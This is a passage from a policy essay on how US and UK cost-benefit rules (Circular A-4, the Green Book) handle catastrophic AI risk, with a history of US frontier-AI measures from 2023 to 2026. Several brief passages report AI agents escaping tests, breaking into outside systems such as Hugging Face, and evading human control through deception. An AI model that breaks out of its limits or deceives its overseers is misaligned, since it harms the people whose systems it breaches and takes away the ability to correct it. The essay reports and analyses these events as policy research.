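An agency must first show that federal action is necessary, usually because a market has failed. It can easily show this for catastrophic AI risk. A developer whose model helped start a pandemic could pay for at most a small fraction of the damage, so it has too little reason to prevent that damage. Economists call such a loss to outsiders an externality. The agency must also consider whether lawsuits, state laws or industry standards could deal with the problem instead.

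The analyst then describes the baseline, the world as it would develop without the rule. For AI, the choice of baseline could decide the result. If frontier developers would have run the required tests anyway, under their own frameworks or California's law, a federal rule costs little and achieves little. If competition would have led them to drop the tests, the same rule costs more and may prevent a great deal of harm. OMB recommends calculating the results for more than one baseline when several are reasonable and the choice matters.

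Analysts then estimate the benefits and costs, in money where possible. When important effects can't be valued in money, OMB tells analysts to do a break-even analysis. The Justice Department did one in 2012 for its standards against prison rape. It found that the standards would justify their cost if they prevented a small fraction of the roughly 200,000 cases a year.

Rules with higher stakes require more analysis of uncertainty. For a smaller rule, an analyst may describe the main uncertainties in words or vary the assumptions one at a time. For a rule with economic effects above $1 billion a year, OMB requires a formal analysis that assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. Even a small chance of catastrophe can cross this threshold. American agencies value a statistical life at roughly $13 million, so a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that 100,000 people will die is an expected loss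 of $1.3 billion a year. More serious alleged dangers are therefore more likely to require formal probabilities, which witnesses on AI cannot agree on.

When data are missing, OMB suggests that analysts ask experts to estimate the likely range of a key quantity, or use the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and revise their own. A computer simulation then combines the estimates into a distribution of costs and benefits. OMB treats expert judgment as an ordinary tool, so a forecast by AI researchers would be admissible in principle, though that doesn't settle how much weight it deserves.

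If even that is impossible, analysts may present distinct scenarios without saying how likely each one is. OMB had in mind cases where a few scientific studies have sharply different results. The OECD's four scenarios for AI in 2030 would fit this approach well. A decision-maker would learn from them what the rule would do in each future, but not whether to adopt it.

#### The value of waiting

OMB also wants agencies to consider doing more research before they regulate if the uncertainty could change the conclusion. Agencies then compare deferring the rule with the various forms it could take. They can value deferral with "real options" methods, which economists developed for irreversible business investments.

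Suppose the lake town's council can order the factory to build a cooling tower at an unrecoverable cost of $3 million. The warm water has a 50% chance of being dangerous, in which case the tower prevents $10 million in losses. Otherwise it prevents nothing. Ordering the tower now has an expected value of 0.5 × $10 million − $3 million, or $2 million. If the council instead measures the ice for one winter and orders the tower only if the danger is real, the expected value is 0.5 × ($10 million − $3 million), or $3.5 million, minus any expected harm during that winter. Ignoring discounting, waiting is better unless that expected harm exceeds $1.5 million.

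Delaying a rule for further study makes sense when the rule has heavy sunk costs and the danger grows slowly. It works less well if a year of study would not settle the question, or if any harm that might occur during that year is irreversible. OMB addresses the second problem by telling analysts to examine how delay would affect health, safety and the environment. The agency must weigh those effects against the benefits of waiting, so an official worried about AI would have to argue that the expected harm from another year without a rule is large.

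#### Expected values and discounting

By default, analysts assume that society is risk neutral, which means that only expected value matters. The certain loss of 1,000 lives counts the same as a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a million. Many people would object that a disaster that kills a million people does damage that 1,000 separate deaths do not, such as the collapse of hospitals and governments. Analysts can include that damage in the size of the loss. They can also depart from risk neutrality, but must explain why.

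OMB asks for two discount rates. The 7% rate approximates the pre-tax return on private investment, which the economy gives up if a rule displaces investment. The 3% rate reflects how people trade present consumption for future consumption, which OMB inferred from the return on government bonds. If a rule prevents a $1 billion loss in 50 years, its benefit today is $228 million at 3% and $34 million at 7%. Preventing the same loss in five years is worth $863 million at 3% and $713 million at 7%. For effects on later generations, analysts may add a calculation with a lower but positive rate.

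#### Precaution as a source of bias

Circular A-4 is least favourable to catastrophic claims in its passages on cautious estimates. According to the Circular, worst-case analyses are "not usually adequate" because they omit the rest of the probability distribution and cannot be used to calculate an expected value. Conservative assumptions, including those from "precautionary instincts", are "incompatible with benefit analyses" because they raise the estimated benefits above their expected value.

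OMB's reasoning is sound, though limited. If analysts use the average estimate for costs and the most alarming one for benefits, the comparison is biased before the decision-maker sees it. A government that did this for every danger would spend too much on the risks it understood least. OMB therefore wants analysts to keep caution out of their estimates. Officials may still prefer the safer option afterwards, but they have to do so openly.

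OMB was deliberately suspicious of precaution in 2003. Its report to Congress that year, OMB (2003), includes a section titled "Preventing Excessive Precaution". OIRA had also asked the public how much precaution was appropriate, and invited examples of risk assessments by US agencies that "appear unbalanced". The Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, complained that the wording seemed designed to attract comments hostile to the precautionary principle.

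### Where the text leaves room for catastrophe

This procedure can still take account of a catastrophic risk. OMB objects to using a worst case on its own, but an expected value has to include the worst outcomes along with the rest. An analyst who left out a small chance of mass death because it was embarrassing or hard to estimate would understate the expected harm.

Circular A-4 gives agencies more room to consider unquantified effects than its reputation suggests. Agencies should list these effects, explain why they have no figures for them, and highlight the most important ones based on their certainty, size and reversibility. A lasting loss of human control would rank near the top for size and irreversibility but near the bottom for certainty. If an unquantified effect decides the choice, the agency must explain its reasoning clearly, but it does not have to estimate a figure for it.

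Agencies have used this freedom. In 2014 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required rear-view cameras in new cars, although the costs exceeded the benefits it could measure in money. It relied partly on harms it could not price, such as the suffering of a parent who backs over their own child. But the agency had records of how many people died this way, while an AI regulator would be asking for the same leeway without a record of past catastrophes.

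Dan Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the guidance is too vague. In Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), he describes harms without reliable probabilities as a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis. He concedes that decision science has no agreed solution for uncertain catastrophes, but says it has moved beyond the advice OMB has offered since 2003. His main example is climate change, with its possible tipping points. The criticism applies at least as strongly to AI, because people studying AI risk lack the kind of physical models that climate scientists have.

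Farber points to the US rules on environmental impact statements as a better starting point. For decades, those rules required federal agencies to discuss catastrophic impacts, even unlikely ones, provided that credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it did not rest on pure conjecture. This is close to the European courts' test, though the rules only required agencies to disclose such impacts, not to act on them. The Trump administration withdrew the rules in 2025.

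### The 2023 revision and its reversal

In April 2023 the Biden administration published a draft replacement for the Circular, and OMB adopted the final version in November. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes how the main discount rate rose from 1.7% in the draft to 2% in the final version. OMB dropped the 7% rate as a standard case and told analysts to account for displaced investment separately. At 2%, avoiding a $1 billion loss 50 years from now is worth $372 million today, eleven times its value at 7%.

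The revision also gave analysts more scope to count effects outside the United States and to give extra weight to the gains and losses of poorer people. Counting effects abroad matters for AI, since most victims of an engineered pandemic would not be American. OMB also made more room for risk aversion by letting analysts use a certainty equivalent, the sure loss people would accept to avoid a gamble. For a small chance of a very large loss, this can be well above the expected loss.

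OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) warned that a monetary total that omits important effects does not adequately summarize a rule's effects. OMB added that agencies may now be able to quantify effects they could not ten years earlier. However, while the 2003 version says analysts "should" run a break-even analysis if unquantified effects are likely to be important, the 2023 version said only that they "may" consider one.

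Eight outside experts reviewed the draft. One of them, Cordes, supported an update with caveats in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026). In *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, Blomquist asks whether OMB ignored a consensus among the reviewers, and focuses on discounting, distribution and whose welfare should count. The dispute was not mainly about how to handle catastrophe.

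Critics outside the review panel also focused on those changes. Kenkel, a former president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, found many of the draft's updates useful but objected that others departed from standard practice. Kenkel credited the 2003 text with helping agencies write good rules without excessive costs. In comments published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, business groups asked OMB to withdraw the draft and make only technical updates. They had reason to worry because, as The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) notes, the changes generally made it easier for an analysis to support regulation.

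The new discount rate would have made little difference to the analysis of a catastrophe that someone expects by 2030, and analysts would still have needed an estimate of its probability, whatever rate they used.

The 2023 version of Circular A-4 had little time to affect rulemaking. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), it applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one. OMB did so on 12 February. OMB's published list of memoranda shows no further change to the Circular up to late June 2026.

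#### Ten repeals for one rule

Executive Order 14192 also requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes a new one, and to offset the new costs with savings from repeals. Clark says Executive Order 12866 remains in force and agencies must still weigh benefits, including when they repeal a rule. But benefits do not count towards the offset. If a rule on AI testing cost $150 million, the agency would have to find $150 million in savings elsewhere, even if the rule prevented a pandemic. When calculating the offset, agencies use only a 7% discount rate for costs.

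Clark's guidance narrows the order's exemption for national security rules, which might otherwise cover AI rules. A cost-benefit analysis must show that the rule's primary direct benefit is to national or homeland security. For an ordinary binding rule, the agency and OIRA must also agree that there is "good cause" to skip the usual public consultation. An agency that had spent a year consulting on AI safety would struggle to claim good cause. Emergency rules can also get relief, but usually only extra time to find the required repeals.

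Repeals move faster. An October 2025 memorandum set presumptive deadlines for OIRA to review them, 28 days for those that need a factual record and 14 days for some others, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*.

### When the numbers are missing

Agencies produce a complete analysis less often than the guidance implies. OMB's reports to Congress in the mid-2010s each covered more than 500 major rules from a ten-year period, and agencies had put a money value on both benefits and costs for fewer than a quarter of them. Some of these gaps are harmless, because many of the other rules mainly moved federal money from one group to another. But in 2007, Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley found serious omissions even at the EPA, which has more economists than most agencies. Of the 74 EPA analyses they examined from three presidencies,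 a significant share did not report net benefits or consider alternatives.

Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, criticised agencies' reliance on unquantified benefits in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty* (2016). They argue that an agency can use such benefits to justify almost any rule, and nobody can check its judgement. The agency also values these benefits implicitly. If it adopts a rule that costs $500 million and has $300 million in measured benefits, it must believe that the unquantified benefits are worth at least $200 million. Masur and Posner want agencies to state their best estimate, however rough, and correct it as they learn more.

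One reply is that a rough estimate can mislead readers more than an acknowledged gap. John Coates of Harvard Law School had made this argument about financial regulation, where the analyst may have to guess how far a rule reduces the chance of a banking crisis. The result looks like a measurement but depends almost entirely on that guess. Environmental lawyers add that once an analysis has a total, officials and journalists quote it and forget what it leaves out.

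Masur and Posner are right that a decision to regulate implies a value for the unmeasured benefits, but only a minimum one. In the example, the agency may think those benefits are worth $200 million or $20 billion. In a break-even analysis, the agency publishes the minimum, and others can debate whether the benefits reach it. This seems a better fit for catastrophic AI risk than one official's guess at a probability. Agencies should use the same approach for costs, because nobody knows what discoveries a delayed AI model would have led to, and an agency can exaggerate that loss as easily as the danger.

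In its January 2026 analysis of a rule for new gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency argued that its earlier figures had given a false impression of precision, and said it would not resume valuing these benefits until it had enough confidence in the modelling. It still estimated the amount of pollution in tonnes and the costs to industry in dollars.

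A single figure for lives saved can suggest more certainty than the science offers, and the 2003 Circular already addresses this by calling for a range together with the expected value. Leaving the benefit out gives the same total as valuing it at zero, a figure that hardly any air pollution specialist would defend. In the years before the change, cleaner air accounted for most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation.

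Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, makes the broader argument that agencies fail to see key benefits of the rules they are now repealing. *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (Farber, 2026) calls the EPA's claimed savings a house of cards. Farber favours environmental regulation, but economists who have often criticised costly rules share some of the concern. Fraas and colleagues object that since January 2025 the administration has told agencies to choose rules for repeal according to whether a statute requires them, without regard to their costs and benefits, which they regard as a break with Reagan's approach. This instruction is also hard to reconcile with Clark's assurance that agencies must still weigh benefits when they deregulate.

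The EPA example suggests that the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe would be hard to include in an American cost-benefit total. Researchers have followed large populations for decades to measure how fine particles shorten lives, and the agency still found the results too uncertain to express in dollars. An AI regulator would have only laboratory studies, a few incidents and conflicting forecasts. By the EPA's standard, its analysis would give an exact figure for the cost of testing but none for the rule's main benefit.

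## What Washington did about frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Federal officials have rarely had to attempt such an analysis for frontier AI, because from 2023 to 2026 they relied mostly on presidential orders, company pledges and a letter to a single developer, none of which has to go through OIRA. A reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 entered the review system, but the department had not finished it when a new president took office.

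### From the Senate hearings to a reporting rule

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that AI could go "quite wrong" and proposed an agency to license models above a certain capability. Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified to the same subcommittee in July. Amodei, the most specific of them, extrapolated from tests with biosecurity specialists and saw a substantial risk that within two or three years AI would let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. Russell valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more and warned that people might lose control of it, but he didn't put a figure on that danger. In September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a short outline of a licensing system without estimating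 its costs or benefits.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to the Biden White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. In October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require developers to report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's definition, adopted without a cost-benefit analysis, gave three examples of such risks: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

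Commerce started with a compulsory survey of developers in January 2024. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposal for regular reporting (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have had to notify the Bureau each quarter if it planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, or a computing cluster above a certain size. It would then have had 30 days to answer questions about its security, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The Bureau wanted to know about tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities or replicate itself.

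The Bureau classed the proposal as significant under Executive Order 12866, which made it subject to OIRA review. It estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together and expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the proposal's thresholds. At that size, the proposal did not need the full analysis that Circular A-4 describes, because each hour would have had to cost $40,000 to reach the $200 million threshold then in force.

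The Bureau of Industry and Security did not quantify the benefits. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for securing military supplies, so the Bureau argued mainly from the needs of the defence industry. It warned that military equipment containing an unreliable model might cause fatal accidents, and that hostile states or terrorists might use AI models to develop weapons. Its announcement called the information vital to making sure the models were safe, reliable and hard to misuse. American officials had to present a threat to human survival as a matter of defence supply, much as European legislators had to present it as a matter for the internal market.

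A rough break-even analysis would have helped the Bureau. At an assumed $200 an hour, the reports would cost $1 million a year. With a statistical life valued at $13 million, they would break even by preventing one death every 13 years. But reports can prevent deaths only if someone acts on them, and the Bureau could not know what it would do with the answers. The estimate also leaves out what a company would lose if its secrets leaked, a real possibility with information that the Bureau itself called extremely sensitive. Even so, the proposal was a cheap way for the government to learn about a danger before deciding whether to restrict anything.

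### The reversal of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, including the instruction that led to the proposed rule. The rule was not final, so Commerce had nothing to repeal, and no agency had to estimate what the government would lose by not receiving the reports.

Vice President JD Vance set out the new position at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety rules, because the rules might benefit the company more than the public. Both are possible costs of regulation that belong in a cost-benefit analysis. Vance acknowledged that some safety concerns would remain, but he did not weigh any of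 them against these costs.

The Trump administration kept some testing of frontier models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to evaluate them for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, calls the administration's approach to regulation a "light touch". In December 2025 Trump issued an order intended to override state AI laws, and in March 2026 the administration urged Congress to set a single national standard.

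### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, says the announcement began the process that led to a new executive order. Its article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, is the fullest criticism of what followed.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after withdrawing a more ambitious draft, as the Hoover Institution notes. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending computer systems and does not mention catastrophe or loss of control. It directs agencies to protect federal networks, set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and prosecute people who use AI to break into computers.

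Under Section 3, which covers frontier models, officials had 60 days to develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government communications, decides which models are above the threshold after consulting other security and science officials. A developer may ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. Early access is meant to help the partners strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

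Trump also ruled out reading section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause doesn't stop an agency from using powers it already has under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers.

The order does not estimate the benefit of government testing or the harm from a month's delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats would be a new target for attackers.

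### A letter and an unpublished framework

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers and sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees. The company could not comply by blocking foreign customers alone, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

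The government did not publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic said the letter cited "national security authorities". HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identified the legal basis as a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The letter's effect resembled that of a product recall, and the public saw neither a risk assessment nor an estimate of what customers would lose.

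Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

The administration finished its voluntary framework by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed it at the White House on 4 August. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who had been allowed to read it.

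Outsiders know about the framework only from people who attended or heard about the briefings. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three of them as saying that it focuses on the cyber risks of leading American models and excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither condition was clearly defined. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. The government then holds it in a secure environment for up to 30 days and logs access in detail, and the company's own employees may use it only to a limited extent.

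If the reports are right, that last provision addresses a danger that many earlier proposals missed. A company can use an unreleased model internally for months, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran partly on one. Leaving out open-weight models creates a gap, because Chinese companies release powerful models in this form and no American review can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

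SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) described access at least 30 days before public release, but the order allows access up to 30 days before release to trusted partners.

#### Voluntary, or a licence in practice

The Center for American Progress argues that the framework has the same effect as a licensing system, even though it does not formally prohibit developers from releasing models without government approval. Every developer saw what happened to Anthropic, and now has reason to expect an export control letter if it releases a model against the government's wishes. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, in the newsletter hightechir, adds two incentives to take part that do not depend on a threat. The government helps choose who gets early access, which makes taking part commercially valuable. And because the tests are classified,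 a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered.

Conservatives and libertarians have made similar complaints. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that was more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from left and right asked in September for the framework to be published. It argues that secrecy helps large developers because they have read the rules and their smaller competitors have not.

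OpenAI had welcomed the plan. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said before the meeting that a national framework with defined criteria and timelines could let companies deploy advanced models safely and quickly. This is a sensible argument for a published framework, but it applies less well to one whose criteria other companies cannot see.

The critics' case is strongest for June and July 2026, when one company lost access to its market and another waited for approval. It is weaker for the August framework, because nobody outside has shown what happens to a developer that declines to take part. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to a power without public criteria or court review.

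### Why Circular A-4 did not apply

Executive Order 12866 binds agencies but not the president. Biden could therefore order reporting in 2023, and Trump could cancel it in 2025 and start a testing scheme in 2026, without the analysis required of agencies. An agency that writes a rule to carry out a presidential order is still bound by Executive Order 12866, as Commerce was in 2024.

The order defines a regulation as an agency statement of general applicability and future effect that the agency intends to have the force of law. Voluntary frameworks and company pledges do not meet the last condition. A letter to Anthropic has legal force but does not apply generally. If Commerce had issued the same restriction for every model above a certain capability, that restriction would have been much closer to a regulation.

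Rules about military or foreign affairs functions are also exempt from OIRA review, but this exemption does not cover rules on the import or export of non-defence goods and services. A general export rule for commercial AI models could therefore still go to OIRA. However, the Export Control Reform Act separately exempts such controls from the usual duty to consult the public and from the ordinary route for challenging an agency in court. This allows the government to restrict a model within days and makes the reasons difficult to test afterwards.

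These exemptions have sensible justifications. OIRA can take 90 days to review a rule, but the government has only 30 days to examine a model. Publishing the NSA's tests would show attackers what the government can detect. When a company freely accepts a burden, that is some evidence that it considers the burden worthwhile.

Consent is poor evidence, though, if the company fears punishment, and it is no evidence of how the agreement affects people outside it, such as customers who wait longer or smaller developers who lose business to "government-approved" models. National security also doesn't prevent officials from analysing costs and benefits, since they could do so in secret. The cost of a 30-day delay is one of the easier numbers to estimate in this field, and an agency could compare it with the cyberattacks that a month of testing might avert. The administration has not released any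 such comparison.

### Which warnings got through

The 2026 order addresses only one of the three dangers in Biden's definition, a model's ability to hack. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. Hacking suits the security approach because testers can count the vulnerabilities a model finds, compare the result with a threshold and repeat the test on the next model. The NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency already work on this kind of threat, so the officials who received the warning knew how to respond.

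Cyber capability was also urgent in 2026, because Anthropic had just announced a model that could find and exploit flaws in systems the government depended on. Being measurable was not enough for a risk to be included in section 3, which contains no test for biological weapons even though uplift studies also produce measurements. The Action Plan of 2025 does cover biological weapons, and the August framework may too, since its reported category of "national security risk" is undefined.

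Policymakers took up loss of control again after AI agents escaped from tests. In July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. On 29 September, Trump met company leaders, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The White House now lists xAI's commitments under SpaceX. The companies promised controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, outside audits, and review by an independent board committee, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing them.

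Under the December timetable, the companies' promise on alignment requires them to announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Washington had accepted a version of the loss-of-control warning that resembles a computer break-in. None of the published American measures of 2026 sets a test or threshold for the more extreme claim that people might permanently lose the ability to correct AI systems.

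The companies also agreed to appoint an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the agreement in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but sees questions it leaves open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagrees. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risk, because the public suffers the consequences of their unsafe decisions. A pledge does not answer this argument from externalities,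 because a company can drop controls it finds too expensive.

### The dispute over pacing

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were concerned about AI systems that build better AI systems. If each generation speeds up the next, people have less time to notice and correct mistakes. Governments would need the tools before they could agree to slow this process down.

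Amodei called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside their laboratories. It would also let the government block a risky training run. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, because an undetected fault could pass into its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause, and this wait would delay only the use of a new model for AI research. Anthropic postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

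Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks had already used the term against Anthropic in October 2025, when he accused the company of a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering" and blamed it for state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. His reasoning resembles Vance's in Paris.

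Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, but it does not settle whether the rule is worth having, because a rule that benefits companies can also prevent harm, and a witness with a financial interest may still be right. Testing requirements would most burden a small developer trying to reach the frontier, which supports Sacks. But the waiting period would mainly hold back the developers with the strongest models, which in November 2026 included Anthropic. The administration's own framework could also be accused of favouring incumbents, and it has the added problem that outsiders cannot read it.

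A cost-benefit analysis could resolve part of this disagreement. An agency could estimate compliance costs for developers of different sizes and the value of the research lost in a 60-day wait, and could check whether a lighter rule for newcomers would leave a dangerous gap. The agency would still have to judge how much the wait reduces the chance of catastrophe, which neither Amodei nor Sacks has established.

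Trump continued to oppose federal legislation in September, and Duball wrote that Congress was at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. Several newer bills would go further than the executive order. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, told Nolan that the subject belongs in an agency the public can see and question. The Center for American Progress regards that bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to set terms for restricting a model. The Center wants any such power to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The Congressional Research Service also lists a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency,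 risk assessment and security testing.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written for its clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings, subpoenas and much more legislative activity from January 2027, including questions about how companies test their models before release. Trump can still veto a bill. If one became law and gave a civilian agency the power to write binding rules for frontier models, the agency would probably have to submit to OIRA an estimate of the costs and benefits of preventing an AI catastrophe, which Washington has so far avoided doing.

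## The United Kingdom: appraisal under the Green Book

A British official could make such an estimate without pricing the main benefit. In the Green Book, its manual for judging proposals, the Treasury asks officials to state costs and benefits in pounds where possible, much as OMB asks for dollars. But officials then decide by "value for money", which the Treasury defines as a balanced judgement. Departments must follow the manual when they plan significant public spending, and should also use it when they assess regulations.

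### The case for a balanced judgement

Transport economists have long experience of pricing an hour saved on a train, but nobody has comparable data for pricing a smaller chance of an engineered pandemic. If officials chose between proposals only by the ratio of priced benefits to costs, they would nearly always choose a railway over preventing a pandemic, however dangerous the pandemic. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) therefore tells them to consider unpriced effects too. They must also weigh how well the proposal meets its objectives, who gains and loses, what it costs the public sector, and how far the estimates could be wrong.

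HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026) tells officials not to reject a proposal because its benefit-cost ratio falls below some fixed level, such as two. Even a proposal with a ratio below one may be value for money if it has large benefits that nobody can price. Officials should use ratios only to compare different ways of meeting the same objective, so a programme to test AI models does not need a higher ratio than a road bypass. The Treasury made these changes for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. Regional leaders had complained for years that the Green Book was holding back investment outside London and the south-east. But the changes also help a biosecurity programme with a low ratio.

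Ministers also set the objectives, and the Green Book is only a method for finding the best way to meet them. If a minister has decided to guard against AI-enabled weapons, officials can start by comparing ways to do so, without first proving that the harm multiplied by its probability exceeds some sum.

The weakness of this approach is that a balanced judgement is hard to check. Masur and Posner's complaint about unquantified benefits in American rules applies at least as strongly here. The Treasury responds by closely scrutinising proposals with low ratios, publishing the business cases for major projects, and having officials list every significant effect in a summary table. Outsiders can then see which effects officials considered, but not how much weight they gave each one.

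### From rationale to preferred option

Suppose a department wants to fund a public laboratory that tests frontier models. Its officials begin with the rationale, explaining why companies will not do the work themselves. One good argument is the externality that would also justify an American rule. Another is that knowledge about safety is a public good, since other developers can use it without paying. Rivals may also each be willing to test more thoroughly if the others do the same.

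The officials then describe "business as usual", the British name for the baseline. HM Treasury warns that exaggerating the risks of business as usual makes government action look too attractive, and that understating them does the reverse. An official who expects a loss of control by 2030 and one who dismisses the idea would write very different baselines for the same laboratory.

They also need a theory of change, which explains how the money will lead to the result. In this case, the laboratory finds a dangerous capability, the developer learns of it and adds safeguards, and fewer people can misuse the model. The Treasury wants evidence for each step. If the developer is free to ignore the finding, it may not add the safeguards.

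The objective must be specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-limited. "Prevent human extinction" fails because nobody can measure progress towards it. "Test every leading model for help with biological weapons by 2028" meets these criteria, but it describes an output, and the Treasury prefers outcomes. A laboratory could test every model on time without making the public any safer.

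Next, officials draw up a long list of options and cut it to about five. The shortlist must include business as usual, and normally includes a "do minimum" option that only just meets the objective. Officials then compare these options in detail, usually by cost-benefit analysis. If they cannot put a monetary value on the main benefits, they use cost-effectiveness analysis, which measures only the costs in money. Suppose an in-house team could test 30 models for £60 million (£2 million each) and contractors could test 20 for £50 million (£2.5 million each). The in-house team is better value if the tests are equally good, but this comparison does not show whether testing models is worth £60 million.

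The Treasury gives national security as its example of an effect that officials generally cannot value in money. An official who presents an AI-assisted biological attack as a security threat can therefore describe the harm in words. If the same official presented the deaths as a loss to public health, reviewers would be more likely to ask for a money value, because the government routinely values changes in the risk of death.

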